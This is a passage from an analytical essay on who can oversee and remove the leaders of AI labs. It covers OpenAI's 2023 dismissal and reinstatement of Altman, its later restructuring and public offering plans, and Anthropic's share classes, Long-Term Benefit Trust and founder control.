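However, the chapter goes beyond its evidence in suggesting that drift may be inevitable. It assumes that staff acted for profit, which their signatures alone cannot show. Regulators also prevented OpenAI's nonprofit from losing control in 2025, so commercial pressure did not fully succeed.

Neither remedy does much to reduce dependence on a founder. If investors think the company cannot survive without its chief executive, a kill switch lets them threaten the people who might dismiss him or her, so it has the same flaw as a clause that applies on dismissal. One proposal in the Harvard chapter is to pay staff partly according to safety results, which could weaken their interest in a high share price. But safety is hard to measure, some harms appear only years later, and start-ups have little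 besides equity to offer scarce researchers.

### What a public listing would disclose

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at $852 billion. Outside investors learned little from this because only the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, sees a confidential draft. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

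A public S-1 would have to describe the material risks of losing Altman or other leaders. It would also disclose executives' pay and employment terms, how much stock directors and large shareholders own, important contracts, and significant dealings with businesses in which Altman has an interest. Investors could then see who can remove him and what his departure would trigger under these agreements.

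Investors can price founder control only if they know about it, and Anthropic's filing shows how much disclosure can change what they know. Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) gave governance the widest score range on its scorecard, 5.5 to 8.5, partly because it did not know whether the founders had special voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put founder control first in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the document that the founders will largely run the company through a special share class, and that the trustees will take over once enough founders leave.

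In an interview on 11 September, Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, so investors will have to wait for a listing (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety, and said the company must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in shareholders' interest. This is weak evidence that OpenAI is not drifting away from its moral commitments, because market conditions could also explain the delay. Markets were unsettled, and SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after an initial rise following its own listing.

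Disclosure rules would have done little to slow events in November 2023. A listed US company has four business days to report a chief executive's departure to the regulator, and it does not have to give the board's reasons. OpenAI dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, and Thanksgiving fell the following Thursday, so its deadline would have been 24 November if it had been listed. That was two days after it announced his return.

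A listing could make more difference to employees. Once any initial ban on sales ended, they could sell shares on the market without waiting for a tender offer that a few private buyers might cancel if the chief executive left. They would still lose money if the share price fell.

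## Whether a board can oversee and replace a lab's leader

A board can fail to remove a chief executive because the company would suffer badly without that person, or because that person and their allies hold the votes. These two problems need different remedies.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board was constrained only by the company's dependence on Altman. He had no special votes, and the directors dismissed him lawfully, then gave way to the staff revolt and Microsoft's offer. At Meta, which also builds large AI models, the constraint is voting control. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, according to Benzinga, so Meta's directors could train an excellent successor and still be unable to install that person against his wishes. Cancelling a founder's extra votes does not help a board that expects the staff to leave with the founder.

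Each problem can make the other worse. A chief executive whom nobody can vote out has little reason to train a replacement, and a founder whom investors consider irreplaceable is in a good position to ask them for extra votes.

### OpenAI's new board and structure

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the inquiry that Altman had accepted when he returned. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that the inquiry attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They had moved quickly, without warning important partners or letting Altman answer their concerns.

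The most important question is why the directors lost trust in Altman, and the summary of WilmerHale's inquiry doesn't make clear whether the firm believed he had misled them or their relationship with him had broken down. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the inquiry, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

Altman regained his board seat when the inquiry ended. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. In 2025 Simo, one of the directors appointed to supervise Altman, took a senior job at OpenAI under him.

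In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Formally, Altman is therefore no harder to remove than he was in 2023.

In practice, the Foundation could lose a lot of money by dismissing Altman. Stokel-Walker puts its stake at 26%, which would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in June 2026. If the dismissal cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $22 billion it could have spent on charitable work. The old nonprofit had a less direct interest in the share price, because it would receive whatever profits remained after investors reached their caps.

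Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but has no vote there.

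The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, a power the 2023 board lacked. Altman or someone he designates still decides first whether a model is safe enough, but directors who disagree with him can now block the release without dismissing him. This matters because a board whose only serious sanction is dismissal will rarely use it on a leader the company depends on.

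These protections depend partly on an agreement that OpenAI could try to renegotiate. Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the argument about guardians, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the terms.

### Altman's outside investments

Conflicts of interest are a good test of a board's oversight because directors must check the chief executive's account of his own affairs. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that Altman had invested in more than 400 companies, that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion, and that a growing number of them did business with OpenAI. His investments included Reddit, which had just licensed its users' posts to OpenAI, and Helion, a nuclear fusion company that was negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity.

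OpenAI replied that Altman had followed its conflict policies and been open about his investments. It had disclosed his shares in Reddit when it announced the deal with the company, and had said that its chief operating officer led the partnership and its independent directors approved it.

These precautions are sensible but limited. The chief operating officer reports to Altman, so he was negotiating with a company in which his own boss held shares. Directors can also review only the interests they know about. Helen Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the old board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. Even if that is right, the directors should not have had to discover his ownership for themselves.

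The reports explain why the old directors' complaint about candour mattered, even though no report establishes that OpenAI got a bad deal from any of these companies.

### How Anthropic divides the votes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company expected to keep about $117 billion, including money from a private sale to suppliers. Its prospectus sets out five classes of common stock.

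| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
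| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors with its Class T share, though one of the four seats needs an additional approval. The holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three directors and decide general shareholder matters. The founders have 50.1% of these votes, so they win whenever they vote together.

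Anthropic's seven founders have far more votes than their investment would normally give them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, by his figures. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without giving up control of the Class F share.

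Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct that share alone. Four of the seven founders must agree on a vote, so he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need two of the other five. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), Mann has no say because he is not one of the seven, though Anthropic still calls him a co-founder.

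### Whether Anthropic's trust could have Amodei removed

Accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right, because the trustees act mainly through the directors they elect. Anthropic's charter before the listing also required it to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

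Removing Amodei would therefore require a majority of the board. If the three directors outside the trust's control supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him, so one empty seat among those four could keep him in office. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, one short of a majority.

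The trustees can replace directors who disappoint them, and they choose new trustees themselves. They must give advance notice of those choices to the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits, so the notice gives a founder early warning but not a veto. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill seats on that committee, but exempts companies that a single holder controls.

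According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if they act together with employees. Before the listing, investors held what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch" over the trust. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's lawyers described that power as a safeguard for stockholders. They wrote that the threshold for using it rose over time because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology grew more powerful. If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to overrule the trust now work at the company.

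During OpenAI's crisis, staff could defeat the directors only by threatening to leave. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan that would give Anthropic's staff some formal control, through special employee shares that break ties on some corporate issues. The shares would carry no general right to choose the chief executive, but trustees who expect founders and staff to unite against them may still hesitate to support a dismissal.

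Some of the outside pressure on Anthropic's board is weaker than it was on OpenAI's. The money from the share sale has already arrived, so nobody can withhold it if Amodei leaves. Anthropic also buys chips and computing capacity from several companies, whereas OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone. But Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due within twelve months of 30 September 2026. Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw further financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

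### What happens when Anthropic's founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the founders' voting company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Founders can name successors in order of preference, but the names are confidential, so other shareholders cannot judge them. After the share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which will slow any attempt by shareholders to take over the seats they elect. The founders would no longer have a majority in the vote for those seats, but the trust would keep its right to elect most of the directors because its Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

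Spreading control among seven people makes Anthropic less dependent on any one person's votes, but it does not settle who would run the company if Dario Amodei left. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company lists his reputation among its risk factors. This warning covers more than the risk of losing him, because a damaged reputation could hurt Anthropic while he is still in charge.

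Elon Musk's power is more concentrated. His lab xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and Benzinga reports that he has significant voting power there through a dual-class share structure. Most of his xAI co-founders had left by early 2026, so he has no group like the six founders whose support Amodei needs. Directors who lost confidence in Musk over AI would also have to consider how his departure would affect the rocket business.

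### What would have helped in November 2023

A tested successor would have made OpenAI less dependent on Altman, but probably not by enough. In the earlier invented example, keeping the chief executive does 30 units of harm, losing only him does 10, and a mass departure of staff adds 60. Suppose a good successor halves the harm of losing him, to 5. The board can then stick with removal until the chance of a mass departure reaches 42%, instead of 33%. Once Microsoft's offer raises that chance to 70%, removal does 47 units of expected harm, more than the 30 from keeping him, so the directors still give way. The successor would also have to want the job, whereas Murati worked to bring Altman back.

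Direct reporting lines from staff to the board would have given OpenAI's directors better evidence. Much of the case against Altman reached the independent directors through Ilya Sutskever's memo, which relied on accounts he had not fully checked. Regular private meetings with senior staff would have let the directors check those accounts months earlier. The directors could also have learned how employees would react to Altman's removal, which Sutskever misjudged. But executives can use these meetings to undermine a chief executive who is doing a good job, so directors need to check what they hear.

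The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose a board-level committee on AI safety. Such a committee might have ensured that directors heard about ChatGPT before its launch, but it would have done little to prevent the dismissal, which WilmerHale attributed to lost trust. Its value depends on who sits on it. A machine-learning professor chairs OpenAI's committee. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, its safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience running large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher.

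Preparing staff and funders would have made the most difference, because Microsoft's offer made a mass departure easy. In the invented example, where there is no such offer, the board keeps to its decision. But if the board had told Microsoft beforehand, Microsoft might have warned Altman in time for him to resist.

A board can avoid this problem by negotiating general terms long before it considers dismissing anyone. OpenAI could have asked the tender offer's buyers to complete the purchase regardless of who was chief executive. It could also have asked Microsoft, as part of their partnership, not to recruit its staff as a group for 90 days after a change of leader. Competition law restricts agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff, so this term would have had to be narrow and brief. Microsoft might have refused or demanded something in return. If it had agreed, the 90-day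 pause would have given the directors time to explain their decision and find a successor, neither of which they had done.

None of these measures works against a leader who controls the votes. Overseeing or replacing such a leader requires changing the voting rights, for example by setting a date when the extra votes expire or by having a separate body elect most of the board.

### The case for founder control

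Supporters of founder control value continuity. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. A company that may have to delay a profitable model for safety reasons needs leaders whom shareholders cannot replace for doing so. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Shareholders worried about lost sales might have pressed a company whose leaders were easier to replace to give in. But Anthropic was still private at the time and took this position without the Class F share.

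Investors have often done well under such arrangements. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, Lichtenberg reports. Technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights in companies they already expect to succeed.

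The main objection is that a founder's good judgement today does not guarantee good judgement in ten years. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that dual-class companies had a valuation advantage when they listed, but that it faded and became a discount after several years. Anthropic ties the end of its founders' control to departures, so if the founders stay together, they keep their votes even if their decisions get worse. The trust is the main check, and founders helped to select its initial members. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on the trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

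Founder control is easier to defend when a group must agree, when an independent body elects most directors, and when the founders' extra votes eventually expire. Anthropic's structure has all three features, but the second is weaker because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most directors. This structure allows better oversight than one person holding a permanent majority, but it has not yet faced a serious dispute between the trust and the founders.

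### When the public depends on a few people

Chatham House, an international affairs institute, has raised a wider concern that the positions of a few individuals shape a technology of public importance. This differs from an investor's key person risk in both who bears the harm and what causes it. Investors can choose whether to buy shares, demand a lower price for them and spread their money among several labs. The public has no similar way to protect itself from the effects of a dangerous model.

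Investors fear losing a leader, but a leader who stays may harm the public by making a bad decision that nobody else can stop. The company's share price may even rise after the decision. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company could therefore cause far more damage than it or its insurers could pay for.

Anthropic's dispute with the government shows the problem whichever side one takes. Supporters of its refusal depended on a small group of executives to maintain it, and opponents had no vote on those executives. Giving shareholders the decision would not solve this, since they are also a small and self-interested part of the public. Legislatures and regulators can set limits that apply no matter who runs a lab, and can require outside checks before a release. Boards would still have to choose and supervise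 a lab's leaders, but fewer decisions of public importance would depend on whether they chose well.
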